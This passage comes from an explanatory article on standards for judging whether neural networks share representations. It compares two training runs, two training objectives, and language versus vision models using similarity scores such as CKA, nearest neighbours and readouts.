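| Untrained speech networks | 0.50 | 0% |
| Model trained on images | 0.33 | −35% |

A score of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because simple features that involve no learning score nearly as high. Comparisons between language and vision models could likewise use untrained networks and pairs of similar models as reference points. These comparisons have no counterpart to the known arrangement of vowels, though, so they can show how much two models agree but not whether either model's arrangement is correct.

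A reliable reference can also be wrong. The vowel measurements were almost perfectly consistent between two halves of the recordings, but they would be just as consistent if the software that finds the resonances made the same mistake every time.

### Three cases

The table applies the five standards to two training runs of one model, to models trained with two objectives on the same data, and to the language and vision models that scored 0.16. In the second comparison, the neighbour scores come from the InfoNCE and spectral networks of Shi and colleagues, and the readout result comes from the networks trained with SimCLR and those trained with labels.

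| Standard | Two runs, one objective | Two objectives, same data | Language and vision, 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As close as two runs | Yes, by definition | No: 0.31, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 | No: about 0.5 for models of the same kind |
| Every level of detail | Not exactly, but the score can stay level | No: already too low at one level | No: the score falls steeply |
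| Same readouts | Mostly, if CKA is close to 1 | Yes for ten categories, otherwise unknown | Partly, on average |
| List of criteria | Nearly all, unless tolerances are strict | Category information, but not the same close neighbours | Broad categories, but not fine detail |

Two training runs of the same recipe share a representation by all but the strictest standards. They fail if the standard requires identical neighbours at every scale, or a CKA of at least 0.99. Few people would conclude from this that the two runs have learned different representations in any important sense, which is a good reason not to require other pairs of models to match exactly.

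For two objectives on the same data, the choice of standard matters most. Stitching shows that networks trained with SimCLR and with labels both provide what a classifier needs to tell ten categories apart, so they pass on that task. The InfoNCE and spectral networks share less than half as many neighbours as two runs of either objective, so they fail if two runs of one objective are the standard. The studies described here don't apply both tests to the same pair of networks, but it's quite possible for a pair to pass the first and fail the second.

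The language and vision models clearly pass the above-chance standard, but their results on the readout standard are mixed. On the Wikipedia pairs, CKA between BLOOMZ models and vision models averaged below 0.4 even at the best layers, so their readouts agree only weakly on average. On ImageNet photographs with long descriptions, CKA between language and vision models came close to its value between vision models. But a few large directions mostly determine that score, and experiments by Cloos and colleagues show that such a score can miss much of the task information.

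The right standard depends on the claim. If the training objective makes no difference, models trained with different objectives should be as similar as two models trained with the same objective. The claim that text can replace pictures is about use, which a similarity score tests only indirectly. A direct test would check whether a simple classifier can identify details that matter in practice, such as a car's pose or a dog's breed, as accurately from a language model's representation of a full description as from a vision model's representation of the photograph.
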